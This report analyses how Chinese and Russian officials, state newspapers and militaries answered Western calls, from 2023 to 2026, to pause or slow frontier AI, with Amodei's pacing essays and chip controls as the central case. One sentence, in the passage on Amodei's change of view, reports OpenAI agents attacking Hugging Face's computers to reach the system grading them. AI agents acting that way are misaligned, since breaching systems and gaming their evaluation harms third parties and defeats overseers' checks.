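# How China, Russia and other non-Western governments and militaries respond to Western proposals to regulate, slow or pause AI

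## The Western proposals and who speaks for the governments that answered them

Since 2023, scientists, company executives and governments in the United States and Europe have repeatedly proposed limits on advanced artificial intelligence. Some want a pause, in which developers stop training frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for a set period or until certain conditions are met. Others want pacing, which slows frontier development without stopping it. Still others want binding law, or norms for armed forces that use AI. In this report, "restraint proposal" means any proposal that developers or militaries limit what they build or use.

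Almost every restraint proposal meets the same objection, that China or Russia would not go along. China matters because its companies build the models closest to the American frontier. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Russia has no model in that class, but it matters because it has fought a drone war in Ukraine and sits in the UN forum on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action), where decisions need consensus.

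### The proposals

- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.
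- During 2023 the US government gathered endorsements for a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is not binding. States that endorse it undertake to keep military AI within international humanitarian law, to test it, and to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves.
- The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI outright and sets duties for high-risk products and for makers of general-purpose models. It applies to any company selling in the EU, Chinese ones included, but military systems fall outside it.
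- In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at practically every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A month later *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offered the full text of a treaty to that end.
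- In July 2026 employees of the leading American laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". As Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI in case that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown at once. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text.
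- In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went further. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable.
- In November Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation to that effect: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

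Chinese officials and newspapers responded directly to Amodei's September essay. Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because models were too weak to act in the world and researchers would have had little to study. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while trying to reach the system that graded them. He hopes a slowdown would give researchers an extra year or two for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability.

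Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee, which Anthropic has committed to do without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, describes four levels of coordination with China in Amodei's essay, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. An intermediate level is a speed limit on self-improving AI, which Amodei models on the Cold War SALT agreements on missiles.

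The plan does include a pause, but only as the last in a series of steps that China would also have to take. Newspapers that describe the essay as a call to halt AI are wrong. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in the November essay he called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable.

### Self-restraint and imposed restraint

This report distinguishes self-restraint, meaning limits a country puts on its own AI, from imposed restraint, meaning limits it puts on a rival's AI. Countries have imposed restraint mainly through export controls. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls were already in force when each Western proposal listed above reached Beijing, regardless of what the proposal itself contained.

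Amodei's September essay contains both kinds. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists the measures he wants against China: no sales of advanced chips, a crackdown on chip smuggling, and an end to unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). He wrote that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his forecast that such steps would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years.

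Amodei sees these demands as connected. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sets out the reasoning: companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because if they slow by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. With a nine-month lead, for example, American companies could put nine months into extra safety work and still be level with their Chinese rivals. If chip controls extended the lead to eighteen months, they could use all eighteen. An agreement under which China also slowed down would give them more time too, because their lead would not shrink.

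From Beijing's perspective, China could offer to slow its own AI development in exchange for something else, whereas chip controls take effect without its consent. If China agreed to slow down while the controls stayed in place, it would be accepting second place for as long as the agreement lasted. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, asked, if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the position contradictory in Global Times. Sinha, an Indian critic with no stake in Beijing's case, found the same tension and counted three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing.

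In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that tone makes the problem worse, because it is unrealistic to call a government a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. This is one reader's opinion, and the study cited in support was about the attitudes of the public, not leaders.

The essay combines a slowdown with chip controls, so a Chinese spokesman asked about it is being asked about both at once. A hostile answer may reject either or both, and a friendly one might seem to accept the controls. A condemnation of the essay is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that Beijing opposes a slowdown. Replies to texts that have no clause on China, such as the 2023 letter, and the actions of Chinese regulators and companies are better evidence.

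People in the West advocate each kind of restraint without the other. The treaty text of November 2025 would bind both sides. Its drafters concede that it would give up the American lead and might expose sensitive information to inspectors, but they regard a race to superintelligence as the greater danger. Anthropic, by contrast, has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies hold a commanding lead because policymakers tightened Chinese laboratories' access to computing power, curbed distillation and sped up the adoption of AI at home. In the other, policymakers failed to build on the lead or loosened the controls, and China competes close to the frontier. President Trump rejects self-restraint and keeps export controls on the most advanced chips. NDTV notes, however, that he has been open to selling China the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip that Beijing has avoided to build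 up its own industry.

Sinha, writing from India, complains that every measure for slowing China also slows any other country trying to catch up.

### Who speaks for Beijing

The description of the September essay as a "Cold War playbook" began circulating the weekend the essay appeared. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, credited the phrase to Xi Jinping, but it came from an editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, as The Korea Times reported. The error matters because it presents a combative tabloid's attack on an American businessman as a personal rejection of a slowdown by China's leader.

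In China, the Communist Party ranks above the state. Xi heads both, as well as the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. Ministries repeat the positions he sets out in speeches, so when he announced a new international AI organisation in Shanghai in July 2026, he was stating policy. Such speeches carry more authority than statements from lower officials, but they tend to be general.

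China's foreign ministry states the official diplomatic position. Its spokespeople work from prepared lines, so their answers reliably show what Beijing wants foreigners to hear but contain little technical detail. One of them, Guo Jiakun, gave the government's reply to Amodei, complaining about "fearmongering" and confrontation. The commerce ministry speaks on chips, export rules and distillation, so it mostly addresses imposed restraint.

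The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. The defence ministry does not command the PLA, but it speaks for it publicly and handles its contacts with foreign militaries. A promise from the foreign ministry does not by itself commit the PLA, which has at times refused military talks while Chinese diplomats were still meeting their American counterparts.

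The Ministry of State Security runs China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage. Its head, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI a day after Amodei's, warning that "hostile forces" could use the technology against China's political system and critical infrastructure. Because Chen is a serving minister, his essay is strong evidence of what the security services fear. However, he was writing about foreign AI, and his warning about American models does not amount to an offer to limit China's own.

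The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, says less to foreigners than the ministries do, but its rules bind companies. Hajdari notes that Chinese models must pass government reviews of safety and content before release. Such legally binding rules are better evidence of whether China restrains its own AI than statements at press conferences.

Newspapers need the most care. *People's Daily* is the organ of the party's Central Committee, and *PLA Daily* is that of the military. Their unsigned editorials, and commentaries under certain house pen names, have official approval. *Global Times* belongs to the *People's Daily* group but has a rougher tone, and its editorials carry less authority than a ministry statement. A signed opinion piece gives its author's view, and its publication shows that the view is permissible, not that it is policy. News reports that quote experts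 are even weaker evidence of a government position. In the *Global Times* report on Amodei, the commentator Xiang Ligang used the words "hostile" and "groundless", and the other people quoted are a robotics researcher in Shenzhen and an academic at Tsinghua University.

### Who speaks for Moscow

Fewer people and institutions speak with authority for Russia. President Vladimir Putin sets the government's position, often at an annual AI conference run by the state-controlled bank Sber. His long-time spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, talks to reporters almost daily and speaks with the president's authority, but he often avoids answering questions. The foreign ministry and its diplomats at the UN state Russia's formal position on military AI, and their votes and written submissions are stronger evidence than any interview. The defence ministry buys and fields the weapons, so its conduct matters more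 than its rare statements on restraint.

It is harder to tell when envoys speak for their governments. Kirill Dmitriev runs Russia's sovereign wealth fund, and Putin appointed him in 2025 to handle economic cooperation with foreign countries. He has access to Putin and addresses Americans directly on social media. His posts may be meant to test reactions to government ideas or may be sales pitches, and they do not bind the ministries.

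Russian state media add little of their own on this subject. Sputnik International's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) relayed the Global Times report. It repeats a Chinese commentator's remark, which a careless reader could mistake for Russian criticism of the slowdown.

### Three predictions about rivals

Western arguments over restraint rest on predictions about how these governments would behave, and there are broadly three.

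The most familiar argument is that rivals would exploit Western restraint. In May 2023, weeks after the pause letter, John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference in Baltimore, "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* also quotes his colleague Craig Martell, the department's chief digital and AI officer, who expected the United States to lose its leadership if it stopped for six months. Sherman named no country, but the reporter for Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* added Russia and China. Trump made the same argument in September 2026, when he called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Reuters, as cited in Kumari (2026), *AI slow down*.

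A more hopeful prediction is that rivals would answer restraint with restraint. The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a version of this idea for the nuclear arms race in 1962. One side announces a small step that it can take without much risk, invites an answer, and takes a bigger step if the answer comes. Writers on AI seldom go so far. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* comes close. It suggests that the United States begin with rules at home and then try to extend them into international coordination, a sequence that would bring its full benefit only if China is willing to join later. But it argues that American pacing would slow China in the meantime even without Chinese goodwill, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. The proposed superintelligence treaty calls for verification, so it does not seem to rely on unprompted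 reciprocity either.

The remaining prediction is that rivals will follow their own course whatever the West does. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because the technology is too valuable and nobody could enforce a halt. By September he was asking for a slowdown, with chip controls to guard against that risk. Hajdari describes China's record similarly but with more cooperation, saying that Chinese officials signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and held talks with Washington while Beijing kept building its own standards and alliances.

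A government can restrain AI for its own reasons. A Chinese rule that delays a model's release is self-restraint, but it is reciprocity only if Western restraint helped bring it about. If the Communist Party wanted the rule anyway, to control the information people get from chatbots, it would have adopted the rule regardless of any open letter from the West.

Exploitation is also hard to distinguish from indifference. Sherman's remark requires only that adversaries keep going, which a government that ignores the West would do anyway. A rival exploits restraint only if it speeds up because the West has slowed, or turns its gains into an advantage it would not otherwise have had. If a government is reciprocating, its limits should follow Western limits and loosen when the West loosens its own. Different parts of one state may also behave differently. For example, China's internet regulator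 could hold back a chatbot in the same month that the PLA orders a new swarm of drones.

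## What governments said in public about pausing or slowing AI

A government may object to slowing AI down, to the proposed terms, or to the motives of the people proposing them. News reports tend to treat all three as refusal, but the original statements from Russia and China differ. The Kremlin turned down a pause in 2023, and one of Putin's envoys dismissed the 2026 slowdown as futile. Chinese officials and state newspapers mostly attacked the terms and the motives. The Chinese officials who made headlines in September 2026 neither endorsed a slowdown nor said China would refuse one.

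### From the 2023 letter to Xi's Shanghai speech

Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, responded quickly to the Future of Life Institute's letter, at a briefing on 29 March 2023. According to *Песков об искусственном интеллекте* (2023), a report by the Russian news agency Regnum, he said that Russia would use AI in its economy and did not intend to suspend AI training, because it did not want to fall behind the countries leading the race. He also considered the fears about AI training unfounded, and remarked that any medicine turns into poison if people misuse it.

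Peskov rejected the slowdown and the diagnosis behind it. He was not objecting to the letter's terms, which included no chip controls and no clause about Russia. His reason fits the letter badly, because the halt would have applied only above the level of GPT-4, which no Russian company had reached. It would have restricted Russian developers little and given them time to catch up. Peskov did not suggest that Russia would use a pause to catch up, and he may not have looked at the details. His answer is good evidence that Moscow would not have joined a pause, but much weaker evidence that it would have exploited one.

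Five days later China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper published in English, took the opposite view. Its unsigned comment piece, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), argued that it was time to press "a suspension button" for giant AI systems because nothing else could keep them from becoming uncontrollable. The photo caption, however, reported that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause or slowdown in GPT-4 technology and promised to work on responsible AI instead. A state newspaper could back a pause outright when the proposal made no mention of China, though the piece was not a statement of policy. At least one prominent Chinese scientist, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also backed the pause by signing the letter.

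*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of international coordination, mentions Yi's signature. The memo is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence and so has an interest in finding such statements. The best known is from Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council on 18 July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

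Zhang, speaking for his government, wanted AI systems tested and evaluated over their whole life, with the ability to shut them off if something went wrong. Supporters of a pause like to quote him, but the pause letter was a request for developers to stop before anything went wrong. A government can want a stop button on every system and still want to build systems as fast as possible. The two ideas overlap in practice, because a government that intends to stop dangerous AI at a critical moment first has to know who is building it.

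In October 2023 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out its own programme, the Global AI Governance Initiative. It asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In the same document the ministry supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. Senior leaders built on this over the next three years:

- At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would end in a "gray rhino", a large danger that everyone can see and nobody deals with. China was ready to discuss robust rules under the UN, he added.
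- In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible".
- On 5 June 2026, as China Daily reported, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning answered a question about cooperation with the United States by saying that AI should not "slide into competition and confrontation".
- On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed". He called for measures to forestall loss of control, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

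Ding came closest to complaining about the speed of AI development, but his complaint was about rivalry. The others asked for rules, institutions and safeguards. MIRI updated its memo in October 2026, a month after Amodei's essay, and had good reason to include any Chinese official it could find who had endorsed a pause or slower development. It includes none, which suggests that no senior Chinese official had publicly endorsed either, at least not prominently.

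### Guo Jiakun's two answers

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered questions about the American slowdown proposal on two consecutive days in September 2026, much more fully on the second. On 14 September a journalist told him that Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called on AI companies to slow frontier development, and that Amodei had said a Chinese lead would put American national security at risk. *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, an article in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews, reports that the journalist was from Reuters.

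Guo replied that AI concerns the common welfare of humanity and that all parties should work together to make it open, inclusive and beneficial. He said that spreading threat narratives, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI and would be in nobody's interest. The state news agency Xinhua published the question and his two-sentence reply (吴 and 曹, 2026, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*).

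Neither sentence is about the pace of development. Trump had played down the idea of a slowdown the day before, which gave Guo an easy opportunity to reject it. Guo could also have welcomed the idea, but he did neither. It is unclear from the text whether the ministry had not yet settled on a position or preferred not to state one.

Translation added to the confusion. English-language reports, such as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), quoted Guo as condemning "fearmongering". In English, complaining of fearmongering about AI usually implies that the technology is less dangerous than others claim. The Chinese phrase is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which could refer to a threat from AI or from China. State television took it to mean China. Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), a bulletin on a Chinese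 financial news site, carries the broadcaster's account, in which the journalist had asked about American AI companies calling China's AI a threat to the United States. The bulletin leaves out the Americans' proposal to slow down, so someone who read only that version would learn just that the ministry had rebuffed an insult to China.

The next day a journalist asked Guo to elaborate, and to explain how China judged the risk of AI helping someone to make biological weapons. 邵 and 吴 (2026) reported his answer for Xinhua in *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义*. Guo said that the faster AI develops, the more firmly people must fix its direction, the more precisely they must regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures to keep it under control. He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before. He said that a few countries or companies could not find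 an effective solution alone, and that the UN should be the main channel. On biological weapons he gave only a general assurance that China guards against misuse.

In this answer, Guo accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis. He treated loss of control as a real danger that grows more urgent as AI speeds up. But he wanted safeguards to speed up to match AI, whereas Amodei wants to slow AI down until safety research catches up. Guo did not say what should happen if safeguards cannot keep up, which is the case that worries people who propose a slowdown.

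Guo's answer restated a policy that was already two months old when Amodei published, so it would be a mistake to read it as a concession to him. The transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026), gives the Chinese title of Xi's July speech in Shanghai, a phrase about joining hands to build a just and equitable system of global AI governance. Guo repeated that phrase exactly near the end of his answer. His line about loss of control also follows Xi's speech closely, so the answer has Xi's authority behind it.

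Commentators in the region thought the dispute was mainly about who controlled the process. OhmyNews argued that China objected to particular American companies setting a speed limit for AI, not to the limit itself. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, made a similar point in *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, a report in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. He thought the two countries agreed that safety matters but disagreed about how to weigh it against development and who defines the rules. Sun accepted that some of Amodei's measures against China could have a legitimate basis in security or intellectual property, but thought they would become tools of competition if they were judged by whether they delayed Chinese progress. He suggested that cooperation start with a few risks that both sides want to avoid and that each can verify.

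This reading fits what Guo said about a few countries or companies acting alone, but it goes further than he did, because he never indicated that China would accept a speed limit written at the UN. Insisting on the UN could let China agree in principle while putting off a decision. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety work, and a framework that needs the consent of most of the world could take longer than that to negotiate. But the ministry had been asking for a UN-centred institution since 2023, so it did not invent the demand to get around Amodei.

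### Statements on distillation and chips that reporters took for replies

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The ministry cannot have been referring to the essay, because it issued the statement on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay.

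The ministry was replying to the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. On 8 September the three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The mix-up probably began with a Global Times report on Amodei that also quoted the ministry, although the newspaper correctly said that the ministry had spoken days before the essay.

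According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry called distillation a neutral, widely used technique and said that American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models themselves. It accused Washington of using its security agencies to serve the commercial interests of a few firms. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the ministry also recalled that Trump and Xi had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, and offered "constructive and professional discussions" on equal terms. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

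The statement is relevant to Amodei's proposals because they include a crackdown on distillation, which Beijing had rejected before he published them. But the ministry was rejecting imposed restraint, and it took no position on whether Chinese or American developers should slow down.

Reporters also linked the essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, to Amodei. The Insider, a Russian-language investigative site summarising The Washington Post, wrote that Chen had tied the slowdown initiative directly to American export controls. In the passage it quotes, Chen complains that some countries exploit their lead in AI, and use the language of national security, to restrict other countries' access to advanced technology. He adds that both the Biden and the Trump administrations used chip sanctions to hold back Chinese AI, but he does not mention a slowdown. Chen's essay ran in China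 Cyberspace, a magazine under the internet regulator, on the same weekend as Amodei's. He had probably finished it before Amodei's appeared, since a minister is unlikely to write and clear a magazine article overnight.

Chen does accept that AI is dangerous, particularly in foreign hands. In the extracts in The Korea Times, he describes technology from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that can find software vulnerabilities "at scale" and carry out complex hacking, and he accuses foreign intelligence agencies of using AI to harvest Chinese data. ABC News quotes his call for China to speed up work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. These fears give a security minister some reason to want American developers to slow down, but at least as much reason to want China to keep up with them.

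### "Cold War playbook" and the state newspapers

The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from Global Times' *Targeting China’s AI*, published on 13 September. The Chinese version, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), has the same phrase in its headline, though the Chinese word for "playbook" can also mean "script". Some outlets correctly credited the phrase to Global Times, including The Straits Times in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Stan's headline attributed it to Beijing, but Guo did not use the phrase or anything like it on either day.

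Global Times argued that Amodei's essay looks like a rational statement about safety but includes measures to contain China, such as curbs on chips and distillation and protection against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It objected above all that the United States would first choke off China to widen the gap and only then negotiate with it about slowing down. That is a fair summary of what Amodei proposed. The newspaper also acknowledged that rapid progress in AI had brought security risks and the danger of "technological runaway", and said these were problems for all humanity.

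The ending reads differently in the two languages. In English, the last sentence stands alone and seems to rule out pacing altogether: "This attempt to 'control the pace' has already lost all meaning." In Chinese, the same words are part of a longer sentence saying that if the West forcibly cuts up the world's AI supply chains and shuts China out, the danger of losing control will grow and pacing of that kind becomes meaningless. This leaves open the possibility of pacing that includes China. Foreign reporters mostly quote the English edition.

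Over the next two days the newspaper turned from the terms to Amodei's motives. Its news report of 14 September quoted Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei. Liu thought technology companies gain from making AI look mysterious and dangerous, because governments then treat them as "strategic infrastructure" and investors value them more highly. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Anthropic wanted protection from cheap Chinese open-source models. A second commentary on 15 September, which Lianhe Zaobao summarised, accused Amodei of presenting commercial self-interest as public interest.

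Xiao distrusts Amodei but also fears the technology. In April 2025, according to MIRI, she had argued for rebuilding trust between the United States and China to address the "existential risks of AI". American sceptics made the same charge about Anthropic's motives, and the Global Times report quoted several of them from the BBC and The Atlantic.

A China Daily editorial on 14 September made much the same case in a milder tone. *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, reports that the editorial called the slowdown a "coordinated play" by Amodei, Altman and Musk to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list, and said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". It ended by asking for cooperation "where neither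 can manage the consequences alone" and recommended starting with the planned dialogue between the two governments.

The charge of coordination is partly unfair. OhmyNews points out that Altman and Musk had publicly supported slower development without endorsing Amodei's measures against China. The complaint about exclusion is also only partly right, because Amodei did want to negotiate with Beijing eventually, but only from a position of strength, after the chip controls had worked. The editorial's objection to rules that others have already drafted applies to that plan.

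In 2023 the same newspaper had printed a call for a pause. The obvious explanation for the change is that the 2023 letter did not target China, while the 2026 essay came with chip controls. Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies had almost caught up with American ones by 2026, so a slowdown would have hurt them more. Two articles by different writers, three years apart, are too little evidence to show which explanation is right.

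Chinese coverage earlier in 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether terms matter most. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes the reaction in April after US Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential risk of AI with two leading Chinese academics. A prominent Chinese commentary, which several websites reprinted, stressed Sanders's fears and his idea of an international treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements. This supports the view that terms matter most, since Sanders was proposing a treaty and Chinese companies were already close to the frontier. But AI Frontiers also found a Chinese article that called Amodei "gentle and elegant" while discussing an essay in which he presented the Communist Party as an existential threat. He was already a well-known advocate of chip controls, so hostile terms did not always produce a hostile response.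 Timing may partly explain the September attacks, which came within a week of the American accusations about distillation and shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi.

### Russia in 2026

On 13 September Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's economic envoy, responded on X to a Financial Times article about the American call for a slowdown. Vesti, the news site of Russian state television, paraphrased him as saying that attempts to force down the pace of AI were "doomed to fail". It quoted him directly only as saying that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle.

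Dmitriev rejected the slowdown as impractical, which leaves open whether he would have wanted one. He did not complain about American motives or the measures against China. He is more involved in AI than his title suggests. When Peskov rejected the pause in 2023, he named Dmitriev and German Gref, the head of Sberbank, as two people who oversaw the development of AI in Russia.

Putin spoke at length about AI at the annual AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026. He said Russia must not "introduce excessive bans or try to block technologies" because "this is simply impossible to do", according to the version published by TASS, the state news agency. Out of context, the remark could be read as a reply to Amodei, who had published the second part of his essay that month.

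Interfax's *Президент России призвал избежать лишних запретов и блокировок*, a report on the same speech, explains that Putin was discussing a domestic issue, how to protect the Russian state, its citizens and its infrastructure from criminals who use AI. He wanted to do this without blocking the technology at home, and with regulation that suited his plans to spread AI widely. A second, similar-sounding remark, about something that bans can no longer stop, referred to Russian employees who use chatbots at work without permission. Neither TASS nor Interfax reports any mention of Amodei or of a pause.

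The speech is still some evidence that Russia's president is unlikely to believe a worldwide halt is possible, since he thinks AI can't be blocked even in Russia, where he controls the police and the internet regulator. He also proposed extending Russia's national AI strategy to 2036 and continuing to develop Russian foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. One of his reasons was the fear that foreigners could press a "button" and make everything in Russia stop working. Chip controls and bans on access to foreign models would strengthen that argument.

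Putin was more worried about AI than Peskov, who in 2023 had dismissed the fears as unfounded. Putin warned that AI agents were becoming more autonomous and could do harm, including in military settings, and that AI could multiply people's mistakes and malicious intent. He mentioned a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks that specialists were calling "black October". Moscow had moved closer to the Western scientists' view of the danger, but it still preferred to respond by building more AI of its own.

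Putin also revised his most famous remark about AI. In 2017 he told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will become the ruler of the world, and Western writers have quoted the line ever since as proof that Russia would never hold back. In November 2026, according to TASS, he described that belief as a thing of the past. He said the situation had changed "radically" and that even the latest AI does not guarantee technological superiority. This view is convenient for him, since Russia is not among the leaders in AI. In principle it also makes restraint easier, because a state loses less by slowing down if leadership no longer decides everything, but Putin did not draw that conclusion.

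### What each speaker rejected and accepted

The table includes statements by the commerce ministry, Chen and Putin because other writers have taken them, or could easily take them, for replies to a slowdown proposal.

| Speaker | Date | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitry Peskov, Kremlin spokesman | 29 March 2023 | A pause, and the fears behind it | That people can misuse AI |
| China Daily, comment piece | 3 April 2023 | Nothing in the pause letter | A pause for giant AI systems |
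| Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | 18 July 2023 | Nothing specific to a pause | Regulation, and the ability to stop AI at critical moments |
| Xi Jinping, president and party leader | 17 July 2026 | Nothing specific to a slowdown | Measures against loss of control; a global framework |
| Commerce ministry | 9 September 2026 | American accusations about distillation (before Amodei's essay) | Dialogue with the United States on equal terms |
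| Chen Yixin, minister of state security | 13 September 2026 | American limits on access to technology | That AI threatens Chinese security; a system to manage the risks |
| Global Times, editorial | 13 September 2026 | Amodei's terms and motives | That AI could run out of control |
| Kirill Dmitriev, presidential envoy | 13 September 2026 | A slowdown, as impossible | Nothing |
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry spokesman | 14 September 2026 | "Threat narratives" and confrontation | Joint work on open and beneficial AI |
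| China Daily, editorial | 14 September 2026 | The terms and motives of the American executives | Cooperation with the United States on shared risks |
| Guo Jiakun, second answer | 15 September 2026 | Solutions by a few countries or companies | Faster safeguards against loss of control; the UN as main channel |
| Vladimir Putin, president | 26 November 2026 | Excessive bans on AI inside Russia | That autonomous AI can do serious harm; protection and regulation |

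## What militaries said and wrote

Most of the people who publicly answered the Western proposals were civilians, who cannot speak for the PLA. The defence ministry's spokesmen, PLA Daily and the professional military journals are better sources for its officers' views.

Military spokesmen, like civilian ones, give official but vague answers, and a signed article in PLA Daily expresses a permitted opinion rather than official policy. Journal articles contain far more technical detail and are written for other Chinese specialists. Their authors therefore have little reason to mislead foreigners, though they do have superiors to please and budgets to defend.

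### Jiang Bin and the "Terminator" warning

Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare. At the end of February 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ended its $200 million contract. In July, the US Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within weeks it told them they could ignore the order for now, according to *美國軍事深陷AI迷局* (2026), an opinion column on the Hong Kong site HK01 that cites The New York Times.

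On 11 March, Jiang Bin, a senior colonel and spokesman for China's defence ministry, answered a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The Hong Kong financial news site etnet says he was also responding to American forces' heavy use of AI against Venezuela and Iran.

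In remarks quoted in TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, Jiang said that people must keep primacy in military uses of AI and that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control". He argued that giving algorithms power over life and death would erode accountability in war and could lead to "technological runaway". He also warned that "a dystopia depicted in the American film The Terminator could one day come true."

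The demand for human control applies to every country, so in principle it covers the PLA. The rest of the statement is about the United States. Jiang objected to a country using its lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", a complaint that applies only to whoever is ahead. He also objected to AI affecting war decisions "excessively", without saying how much would be excessive. The statement is good evidence that the ministry officially treats loss of control as a real danger, but it does little to show that the PLA has given anything up.

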